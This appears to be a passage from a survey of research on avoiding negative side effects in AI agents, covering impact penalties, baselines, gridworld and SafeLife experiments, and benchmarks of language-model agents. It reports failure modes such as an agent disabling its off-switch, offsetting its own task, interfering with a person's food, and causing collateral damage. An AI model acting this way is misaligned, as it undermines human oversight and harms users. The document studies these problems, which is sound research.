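A third robot assumed that the human could see everything. It moved all the items to the cupboard that would be most convenient for a person who knew where they were, and a human looking for the utensils lost 1 point. This robot also knocked over a "wet floor" sign because it assumed the human would see the water anyway. The human slipped and lost 10 points. Only the robot with the new reward walked around the sign.

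These are small demonstrations, and the researchers wrote the possible human policies by hand. The reward penalises a false belief only if the belief lowers the human's return, so the agent isn't penalised for harmless deception. The disk agent could leave a message about where the paper has gone, which would be enough for a user who can recover files, but not for an automatic routine that can't read the message.

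*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) addresses a broader version of the problem, in which AI agents pursue goals about knowledge without sustained human input and so affect what whole groups of people believe. The risks it describes include manipulation of individuals and the loss of human checks on the agents' work.

### Asking which features may change

An agent can also ask the user what it may change. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide features into those the agent may change, those it must not change, and those whose status it doesn't know. The agent treats every feature in the last group as forbidden until the user says otherwise.

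Asking the user about everything would be tedious, so the agent first works out which answers could affect its plan. In one example, a robot has to reach a switch. The shortest path dirties a carpet, and the other paths involve opening a door and perhaps moving one of two boxes. The robot never asks about a third box and another door, because it would leave them alone whatever the user allowed.

If the agent may ask about only $k$ features, it chooses them by minimax regret. For a set of questions $Q$, the maximum regret is

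$$\mathrm{MR}(Q) = \max_{Q',\,C}\,[\,u(Q',C) - u(Q,C)\,],$$

where $C$ is the set of features that the user would in fact allow the agent to change, $Q'$ is any other set of $k$ questions, and $u$ is the value of the best safe policy once the user has answered. The agent picks the $Q$ with the smallest maximum regret. In simulations with ten carpets, the algorithm found these questions much faster than an exhaustive search did. A simpler greedy method did about as well when $k$ was small but fell behind as $k$ grew.

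This method starts from a safe policy and tries to improve it. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers an agent that has no safe policy at first and asks one question at a time until it finds one or proves that none exists. The agent estimates how likely the user is to allow each change. Suppose the disk agent thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the user would let the video leave the disk and a 0.3 probability for the paper. Either permission is enough to free space. The agent expects to ask 1.2 questions if it asks about the video first, and 1.7 if it starts with the paper.

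Choosing the best question is harder when plans share features. With 14 carpets, finding it took about 41 seconds. Two faster methods needed almost as few questions as the optimal method. They favour features that appear in many of the possible safe policies or in many of the combinations that would block all of those policies.

But asking about single features has the same weakness as counting them. If the user allows the paper to leave the disk, plan A is allowed and is shorter than plan C, so the agent has no reason to ask about the backup. A user who would accept plan C but not plan A has no good answer to "May the paper leave the disk?" Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that permission to change one feature may depend on others, and suggest extra categories, such as features that the agent may change if it restores them by the end. These categories make the questions more precise but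 greatly increase the number of policies to consider.

The agent must also recognise when it should ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compared ways of training tool-using agents on examples of wrong actions. None of the trained versions learned to ask when tested on new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant. The paper concludes that agents need positive examples of asking for clarification.

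### Where the list of goals comes from

One objection is that goal and policy side effects only replace a list of constraints with a list of goals or routines, which somebody still has to write. An incomplete list can also do harm. Suppose only the agent can recover files, and the list contains only the goal of watching the video. Plan A then scores 0 and plan B scores 1. Without the list, the planner could have returned either plan, but now it reliably deletes the paper. Klassen and colleagues warn in their ethical statement that preserving the listed goals could cause more disruption to unlisted ones.

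The planner could consider every possible goal, which the definition permits. In the disk example, a user who can perform all five of the agent's actions can initially reach 27 non-empty combinations of the five facts. Plan A puts 20 of these out of reach, while all 27 remain reachable after plan B or plan C, so the planner avoids plan A without any information about what the user wants. But the number of combinations can double with every added fluent, and the experiments were already slow with two to four goals per problem. Equal weights would also make the loss of a worthless temporary file count as much as the loss of the paper.

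The agent might instead learn what other people want. Klassen and colleagues suggest inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's rewards from their behaviour. Alamdari and colleagues mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible sources of value functions, but they list the difficulty of obtaining realistic ones as a limitation of their work. In most of their experiments, the acting agent already knew the right value function. If the assumed value functions are wrong, the agent may do harm while trying to be considerate.

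*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) does without a list by having the agent imagine itself in the other agent's position and apply its own rewards there. This can work if the two want similar things. A disk agent rewarded only for free space would treat free space as the user's goal too, and would have no reason to keep the user's paper.

Wherever the goals come from, the planner can protect only what its model represents. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* argues that every model of a complex real setting is incomplete, including learned models. A list of goals still has an advantage over a list of constraints, because whoever writes it needs to know only what people may want to do. The planner can then work out which facts those goals depend on and which substitutes would work equally well, as it does when it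 accepts the backup in plan C.

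## Measuring lost options instead of listing facts

Klassen and colleagues' planners can avoid interfering with other people's goals only if somebody lists those goals. A few years earlier, reinforcement learning researchers had tried to do without a list. Damage usually removes options (a broken vase can't hold flowers, for example), so they penalised the agent for losing options, without specifying what the options were for.

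Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write such an impact penalty in a general form. After taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state it is compared with. The deviation measure $d$ gives the size of the difference between them, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Unlike a ban, a penalty lets the agent break eggs for an omelette if the omelette is valuable enough. Nothing on the example disk changes by itself, so doing nothing preserves the starting state, which is the baseline in all the calculations below.

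### Relative reachability

A simple choice for $d$ is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But then any irreversible step brings the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. In the disk example, plans A and C both get this penalty, because the agent can't bring the paper back after plan A or remove the backup after plan C.

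Krakovna and colleagues replaced this with relative reachability, which considers every state the agent might want to reach. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and $R$ is the probability that the agent ever gets there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over the set $S$ of all states:

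$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

The max with 0 means only losses count, so a state that has become easier to reach doesn't make up for one that has become harder to reach.

In the disk example, the fluents *paper on disk*, *video on disk* and *paper backed up* can vary independently. *Video backed up* is always true, and *space free* is true exactly when at least one file is off the disk. There are therefore eight possible states, and the agent can reach all of them from the start. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the penalty is the fraction of these states that a plan makes unreachable.

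| Plan | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A: delete paper | 2 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| B: delete video | 8 | 0 |
| C: back up paper, delete paper | 4 | 4/8 = 0.5 |

After plan A, the paper is permanently lost, and the agent can only remove the video or put it back. After plan C, the agent can still put either file on the disk or take it off, but it can't return to any of the four states in which the paper has no backup.

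A lost state is like a broken causal link that no white knight can repair, because no sequence of later steps can make the necessary facts true again. Relative reachability is also close to Klassen and colleagues' score for goal side effects when every complete state is a goal, all goals have equal weight, and only the acting agent will pursue them. But relative reachability has no equivalent of a causal link's consumer, the step that needs the fact, so it counts a state whether or not anyone would ever want to be in it.

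### Irreversible but harmless

Plan C's penalty comes entirely from losing states that nobody wants. The paper has no backup in half the states, and plan C loses all of them. Plan C lost nothing when the planner considered every possible STRIPS goal instead, because a STRIPS goal only requires facts to be true, while a complete state also specifies which facts are false.

The agent still chooses well in this case because plan B has no penalty. But if the video had no backup and the agent couldn't make one, deleting it would leave four reachable states, and plan B's penalty would be 0.5, the same as plan C's. The agent would then choose plan B because it is one step shorter, destroying the only copy of the video rather than making a harmless copy of the paper.

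Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. If the four states without a backup have weight 0 and the others share the weight equally, the penalties in the original example become 1 for plan A and 0 for plans B and C. These are the penalties a careful user would want, but the improvement comes from knowing which states people care about, so the designer has replaced a list of constraints with a list of weights.

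### Attainable utility preservation

A designer may also expect to correct the agent's reward later. But if a factory robot with a faulty reward breaks expensive equipment, correcting the reward won't restore the equipment. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) therefore aims to keep the agent able to pursue the correct goal, even though the agent doesn't know what that goal is. It proposes preserving the agent's ability to pursue other goals, on the theory that an action that damages one ability often damages many.

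Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function $R_i$. For an action $a$ in state $s$, the penalty is

$$\mathrm{Pen}(s,a)=\sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the return the agent could get on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

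$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Pen}(s,a)/K(s),$$

where $R$ is the reward for its actual task, $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight, and $K(s)$ is the sum of the values $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$. This scaling keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

In the disk example, the two auxiliary goals are having the paper on the disk and having the video on the disk. Each is worth $0.9^n$ if the agent needs $n$ more steps to achieve it, and 0 if it never can. Both are worth 1 at the start. Plan A reduces the paper's value to 0, so its penalty is 1. Plan B leaves the video one recovery step away, which reduces its value to 0.9, so the penalty is 0.1. Plan C has the same penalty because it leaves the paper one recovery step away. These figures compare the end of each plan with the start and leave out the scaling, which would halve all three. Adding up the changes step by step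 gives the same totals, since making the backup affects neither goal.

The careful plan now counts as careful under the penalty because someone chose goals about the files and not the backup. Other choices of goals show that the result depends on this choice.

| Auxiliary goals | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on disk; video on disk | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A copy of the paper anywhere; a copy of the video anywhere | 1 | 0 | 0 |
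| Video on disk | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Paper on disk; video on disk; no backup of the paper | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

With only the goal about the video, destroying the paper incurs no penalty. With the odd third goal in the last row, making a backup and deleting the paper incurs a larger penalty than losing the paper altogether. The choice of auxiliary goals therefore determines which side effects are penalized, as a list of facts would have done.

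An auxiliary goal resembles a consumer that may never appear, such as a dish the restaurant's chef might have to cook later. But a planner can tell from a threatened link which fact is at risk and reorder the steps to protect it, whereas the penalty is a single number that doesn't show how to repair the plan. The penalty also includes delays and gains, neither of which would break a link.

Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary goals in their experiments at random. In the disk example, a random goal could give each of the eight states a random value between 0 and 1. An agent with plenty of time would move to the best state it could reach and stay there. If it could reach $n$ states, the best one would have an average value of $n/(n+1)$. This is 8/9 at the start and after plan B, 2/3 after plan A and 4/5 after plan C, so the expected losses are about 0.22 for plan A, 0 for plan B and 0.09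 for plan C. If the video had no backup, plans B and C would again have the same expected loss. Random goals show that plan A removes more options, but they can't distinguish a lost video from an unwanted backup.

### The future-task reward

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter to a user, who may want the agent to do something else in the same environment afterwards. They give the agent an extra reward for being able to do an unknown next task:

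$$r_{aux}(s)=\beta\, D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s).$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, which is to reach a particular goal state. In the experiments, every state is equally likely to be the goal. $V_i^*(s)$ is the expected value of $\gamma^{N_i(s)}$, where $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to reach that goal state from $s$. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before that, which treats $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the task ends at any given step. The weight $\beta$ sets how much future tasks count compared with the current one.

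This basic version gives the agent a reason to prevent anything that would make a future task harder, including things other people do. If a person is about to eat some food, for example, the agent could do more future tasks by taking it away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. Both agents pursue the future task, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The value becomes the expected value of

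$$\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))},$$

where $s'$ is the reference agent's state. The agent gets no credit for a task that would have been impossible if it had done nothing, and no extra credit for being able to do a task sooner.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\beta = 1$ and eight equally likely tasks, doing nothing on the disk earns 0.857, plan A 0.214, plan B 0.812 and plan C 0.406. The plans earn about 0.64, 0.05 and 0.45 less than doing nothing, and these differences are the relative reachability penalties at the same discount. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the two methods create the same incentives whenever actions have deterministic outcomes. The future-task reward therefore has the same problem with the backup. A request for a disk with no backup of the paper is as likely as one for a disk with the paper on it.

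The planning counterpart is a pair of subgoals that the agent must achieve in order. A planner that knows the later subgoal can protect exactly the facts that subgoal needs, but the future-task agent has to guess what comes next. The earlier calculation of $L(\text{plan})$ gave more weight to more likely requests, and Krakovna and colleagues list learning such probabilities from people as future work. They consider possible future tasks simpler to define than side effects, much as a list of goals is easier to write than a list of constraints.

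### Tests in small gridworlds

Researchers first tested all three methods in gridworlds, small simulated rooms where the agent moves one square at a time. In the Box environment, taken from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right. The agent can still move it back from there, but ends up on the other side of the box after doing so. The agent therefore can't return to the exact starting state after taking either path.

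In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and subtracted 1 per move. They scored the safe path as 1 and the corner as 0. After 10,000 training episodes, agents with no penalty scored 0, and so did agents penalised only for losing the ability to return to the baseline. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1. The experimenters tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one with the best true score, a measure that a designer outside the laboratory wouldn't have.

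Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds. An agent received 1 point for completing its task, and the experimenters deducted 2 points without its knowledge if it caused a specified side effect. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner and bumped into a person. The full version of attainable utility preservation passed all five tests with 30 random auxiliary goals, and five goals were enough in the crate test. Relative reachability passed three tests but failed one with an off-switch and another in which the choice of baseline matters. A version of attainable utility preservation that learned by trial and error, without a model of its actions' effects, also failed the off-switch test.

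In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues added Soko-coin, a puzzle in which the agent collects coins and each box can get stuck. Collecting a coin is also irreversible, because the coin disappears. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode. The "reversibility" agent received extra reward for staying able to return to the start.

| Extra reward | Vase in the way | Box | Two boxes and two coins | Three boxes and three coins |
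|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, estimated by a neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward worked only when the task itself could be undone. When the agent had to collect a coin, which was irreversible, the reward gave it no further reason to avoid other irreversible moves, and it pushed the boxes against the walls. In a separate test, an agent could take a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a person ate it. The future-task agent without a reference agent did this in every episode, and the one with a reference agent never did.

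In the table, the exact method failed with only three boxes, and the estimate that replaced it still left about one side effect per episode. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, and a disk with a thousand files, each either present or absent, has far too many states for that. Attainable utility preservation needs only one value function per auxiliary goal, which made it the natural candidate for larger problems.

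### SafeLife

The larger test was SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019, *SafeLife 1.0*). In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A small disturbance can therefore spread a long way. In SafeLife, an agent walks around the grid, creating living cells on blue squares or removing red cells, and then leaves by an exit. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but they are easy to wreck.

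The side-effect score compares the green cells after the agent's visit with the green cells as they would have been without it. Both are averaged over 1,000 further steps, so the score includes damage that spreads later. The score is roughly the work needed to turn one arrangement of cells into the other. Wainwright and Eckersley fixed 100 test levels of each type. They considered it cheating to train an agent with a specific penalty for harming green cells, because they wanted to test whether it would avoid damage that no one had specified.

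The first agents used a standard learning algorithm and received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, which amounts to counting changed fluents. The table shows task performance and damage as fractions of the maximum possible on each level.

| Task | Penalty weight | Task performance | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Create patterns | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
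| Create patterns | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Remove patterns | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Remove patterns | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Remove patterns | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

On levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty weight of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7%, while the damage stayed about the same (0.62 without the penalty and 0.65 with it). During training without a penalty, damage fell by 30% to 50% as the agents stopped wandering, but getting better at the task after that didn't make them any safer.

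Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, which has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds. Their paper, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary goal that meant nothing to a person. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain from each situation, before training on the real task with the penalty.

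| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | higher | 27.8% |
| Remove patterns | about the same | about 75% |
| Create patterns, many green cells | lower | 63% |
| Create patterns, with cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |

The agent penalized for changing cells did less damage on two of the three static tasks (removing patterns and creating them among many green cells), but it earned less reward. On the task with random cells, it usually earned none because it wandered erratically. Attainable utility preservation only lightly penalized changes the agent could easily reverse, such as moving a crate that it could put back.

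Surprisingly, one arbitrary goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that wrecking a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. They couldn't explain why four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one. They also tested the agents on the same small sets of levels used for training, although side effects also fell in a separate trial with a new level in every episode. In SafeLife, disturbing patterns is nearly the only way to lose options, so lost options are a good measure of damage. In the disk example, however, making a backup loses options without harming anyone.

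### When a gain counts as damage

Attainable utility preservation penalises any change in ability, including an improvement, even though a designer would normally be glad if the agent became better able to pursue the right goal. Turner and colleagues penalise improvements to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If the agent predicts that somebody will switch it off unless it acts, escaping greatly increases what it can achieve compared with doing nothing, because it can't pursue any goal once it is off. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage the escape, since the agent gains ability by escaping.

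In the off-switch test, the episode ended after two steps unless the agent disabled the switch. An agent with the full penalty left the switch alone, but one whose penalty counted only losses disabled it, as did an agent using relative reachability.

Penalising all changes in the value of auxiliary goals also penalises ordinary improvements. If *paper backed up* is one of the disk agent's auxiliary goals, its value is 0.9 at the start, when the backup is one step away, and 1 after plan C, so making the backup adds 0.1 to the penalty. If *space free* is an auxiliary goal, its value also rises from 0.9 to 1, so every successful plan is penalised by 0.1 for doing what the user asked. Krakovna and colleagues concede that penalising all differences can impede desirable change more than penalising only losses does.

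Schimpf and Fluri extend this objection in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*. They argue that none of the three methods can distinguish a good large effect from a bad one, so an agent would avoid a drastic action even if people badly needed it, such as stopping someone else from building a dangerous AI. They also point out that the methods assume the agent can observe the whole state, and that the agent must learn its value functions before the penalty works, so the penalty offers no protection when the agent first acts in the real world. They offer arguments rather than experiments, but the gridworld and SafeLife results don't resolve these problems.

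The shutdown argument justifies penalising gains in the *agent's* power, but not a user's gain in options, such as the one the owner of the paper gets when a backup appears. Attainable utility preservation can't distinguish the two because it measures only what the agent itself can do, which is also why it would miss the object the tall robot put out of other agents' reach. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that both this method and the future-task reward protect the agent's own options. It instead requires that any harm to the recipient be acceptable before the agent's own objective counts. A designer could combine the ideas by penalising the agent for other people's losses and for gains in its own power, but would then need to know who those people were and what they could do.

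### From gridworlds to language-model agents

Later researchers reused parts of these methods. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) uses SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent that could transfer to other tasks. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes attainable utility preservation as one of several rewards for an agent that accepts correction, and extends it to agents that see only part of the state. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the auxiliary value functions with scores from any evaluator, such as a smaller AI model.

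*The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) is relevant to the problem of scale because its agent doesn't need a table of all pairs of states. Instead, the paper trains a model of the environment in which the distance between two states reflects how reachable one is from the other. It uses these distances to flag irreversible events, such as a cup tipping over or the agent walking off a cliff. The environments are still tiny, with images of 32 by 32 pixels.

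*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the box puzzle. The models received the grid as text and could revise their own written rules between rounds. With only the visible reward, both typically pushed the box into the corner, for a visible score of 45 and a true score of 35. When they also received a warning after each dangerous step, they typically took the detour and scored 43 on both. The warnings came from the hidden true score, so the models did not discover unaided that the box's position mattered.

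Recent tests of office and coding agents mostly measure damage or unauthorised changes rather than lost options. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests for "harmful success", in which a coding agent completes a harmless request but also does damage, for example by deleting unrelated files. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised and counted any other change as collateral damage. It occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of those that achieved the goal. The rate was highest, at 38.8%, when the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked before acting. Without those tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%.

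A list of authorised changes is easy to check, but the researchers say it measures compliance, not harm. In the disk example, if the user had authorised the deletion of one file, plan A would pass, while plan C would fail because it makes a backup without permission.

Such a list can also miss a loss that involves no change to a file or a message. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests language-model agents on "trap reads", where just looking at something rules out a change the agent needs to make later. The check in *Task Success Is Not Enough* ignores reads. A measure of lost options would register a trap read if the agent's model of the environment included the effect of looking.

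## Compared with what, and for how long

The choice of baseline for an impact penalty hasn't mattered so far in the disk example, because nothing on the disk changes by itself. But most environments also contain people who change things, for example by saving files, eating food or leaving doors open. Researchers have mostly used one of three baselines: the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, or the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

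### Resisting other people's changes

When the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for every difference from that state, whoever caused it. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in the sushi test, where the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes a person's dish off a conveyor belt. With this baseline and either a relative reachability or an attainable utility penalty, the agent took the dish, because it would be penalized if the person ate the sushi, which can't be undone. With either of the other baselines, it left the dish alone.

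Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference, and they define it exactly in their 2020 paper. Their definition considers an agent that receives no reward for the task, only the extra reward meant to prevent side effects. The agent has an incentive to interfere if it can earn more of this reward than it would by following a default policy, such as doing nothing.

Their smallest example has two states. The first turns into the second unless the agent prevents it, and the change is permanent. Let $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ be the probabilities that the next task requires the first or the second state. Without a baseline, the future-task reward gives the agent an incentive to prevent the change whenever

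$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1).$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the agent lets the change happen only if the second state is at least ten times as likely to be needed as the first. An agent that treats all future tasks as equally likely will therefore always interfere here.

### Undoing the task

Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted removes this problem, since the person eats the sushi in that world too, but it creates another. In a second environment by Krakovna and colleagues, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the intact vase counts as a difference. The agent can remove that difference by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its points.

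This is called offsetting. In the experiment, it occurred with every penalty that counted gains as well as losses, and with relative reachability when the number of steps mattered. It did not occur when relative reachability ignored the number of steps, because taking the vase off the belt was reversible and so there was no penalty to offset. Eliezer Yudkowsky's page *low impact* lists offsetting among the difficulties to expect from an AI told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The patients die in the comparison world, so every survivor adds to the difference.

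### Missing what happens later

Turner and colleagues introduced the third baseline, the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the vase is off the belt in the baseline too, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. All the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested with this baseline avoided offsetting. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* still used it in 2025, because it doesn't penalize the agent repeatedly for one action or penalize it at all for staying idle.

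However, a simple comparison after each step misses delayed effects. Suppose the disk agent can also move the paper to a folder that the system empties every night. Right after the move, little has changed, because the paper still exists and the agent can move it back. When the system later deletes the paper, the deletion would happen even if the agent did nothing at that step.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which compares a prediction of what will happen if the agent takes its action and then does nothing with a prediction of what will happen if it does nothing at all. Turner and colleagues compared the two predictions at one later moment, which misses anything that happens after that moment. Krakovna and colleagues averaged over all later moments, giving the moment $k$ steps ahead a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a permanent loss that begins ten steps later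 counts for about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one.

Rollouts penalize the agent for setting up a delayed effect but give it no reason to prevent the effect afterwards. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this, and the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent leaves without closing the door.

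Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), gives a more serious example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and will then keep moving unless it brakes. A red light is ahead, and a pedestrian is on the crossing. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, so it has no further reason to brake at the light.

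Rollouts also have trouble with actions that make sense only as part of a sequence. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that jumps. An inaction rollout predicts the jump but no attempt to land. The paper suggests rolling out the agent's actual policy instead.

The stepwise baseline still allows offsetting if the agent can arrange it in advance. Suppose the disk agent can schedule an automatic recovery of the video for midnight. While the video is still on the disk, the schedule changes nothing and incurs no penalty. If the agent then deletes the video, the rollout includes its recovery at midnight, which lowers the penalty for the deletion. The agent collects its reward, and the disk fills up again without any further action.

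### Penalties as protection intervals

Like a causal link, an impact penalty gives protection for a period of time, but the agent can break that protection if it accepts the penalty. The baseline and when the penalty applies together determine how long the protection lasts and whose actions count as threats.

| Baseline | When the agent pays | Protected stretch | Whose actions count as threats |
|---|---|---|---|
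| Starting state | After every step | Start to end | Everyone's |
| Starting state | Once, at the end | The end only | Everyone's |
| Agent never acted | After every step | Start to end | The agent's, and others' reactions to them |
| Agent never acted | Once, at the end | The end only | The agent's, and others' reactions to them |
| Agent skipped its latest action | After every step | One step to the next | The agent's latest |

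Protection from start to end resembles a dont-disturb constraint, and protection at the end resembles a restore constraint. An agent can also pay after every step and still be protecting only the final state. *All’s Well That Ends Well* proves this for penalties based on the distance $d$ between states. As Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, write it, the agent pays

$$\gamma\, d(s_{t+1};b_{t+1}) - d(s_t;b_t)$$

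at each step, where $b_t$ is the baseline state at time $t$. In other words, it pays when it moves away from the baseline and gets a refund when it moves back. With discounting, all the intermediate terms cancel, and over $T$ steps the total is $\gamma^T d(s_T;b_T)$. An agent that opens the door and closes it again pays nothing in the end. Unfortunately, the same refund is available to an agent that takes the vase off the belt and puts it back.

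The stepwise baseline protects links for one step at a time, starting again from whatever state the agent has produced. Once a link is broken, it is no longer protected, and repairing the damage does not cancel the agent's earlier penalty. This is why the baseline prevents the agent from undoing its task, and also why the agent leaves the door open.

### Offsetting on the disk

Suppose the disk agent runs for five steps and receives a reward of 1 the first time it frees space. Its auxiliary goals are to have the paper and the video on the disk. The penalty weight is 1, and the penalty is 0.1, as before, while the video is deleted but recoverable. The starting state is still identical to the state that would exist if the agent had never acted.

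| What the agent does | Total, compared with never acting | Total, compared with skipping the latest action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes the video, then waits | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Deletes the video, recovers it, then waits | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

When the baseline is never acting, the agent does best by deleting the video, collecting its reward and then recovering the video. At the end the disk is full again, as if the agent had done nothing. (Deleting the video only at the fifth step would also score 0.9, but with any discounting the agent prefers the early reward.) With the stepwise baseline, recovery counts as a new change and adds another 0.1 to the penalty. If the penalty counted only losses, recovery would add nothing to it, and the agent would have no preference between a useful result and a useless one.

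Krakovna and colleagues prefer to keep the never-acted baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. They prefer to prevent unwanted offsetting through the task reward. The designer can reward the agent for every step the task stays done, instead of once when it is completed. If the disk agent earns $r$ for each step with free space, waiting earns $5r - 0.5$ and recovering the video earns $r - 0.1$, so waiting is better whenever $r$ is more than 0.1.

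Lindner and colleagues make three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept real damage. Second, many tasks have no clear finished state. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

The first objection depends on the numbers. If the disk agent could delete only the paper and couldn't back it up, deleting it would earn $5r - 5$, which is worthwhile once $r$ exceeds 1. Any $r$ between 0.1 and 1 therefore works, but only because the penalty for losing the paper is ten times the penalty for removing the video. If the penalty for a task's intended result were larger than the penalty for its worst side effect, no value of $r$ would prevent both problems.

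As an alternative for tasks with rare rewards, Vika suggests restarting the never-acted baseline from the current state each time the agent receives a reward. After the deletion, the disk agent would compare the world with one in which the video was already gone. Waiting would add no further penalty, and recovering the video would add a penalty of 0.1 for each of the four remaining steps. The shopping agent gets its reward only at the shop, so it still has a reason to close the door on the way. But any mess that remains when the reward arrives becomes part of the new baseline, so the agent no longer has a reason to clear it up.

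### Naming the consumer

A classical planner wouldn't recover the video in this example. Plan B protects *space free* with a link from the deletion to the end of the plan, and recovering the video would break that link. Weld and Etzioni's planner gave up its clean-up goal for the same reason. The reward-maximising agent has no such link after it collects its reward, so nothing stops it from undoing the result.

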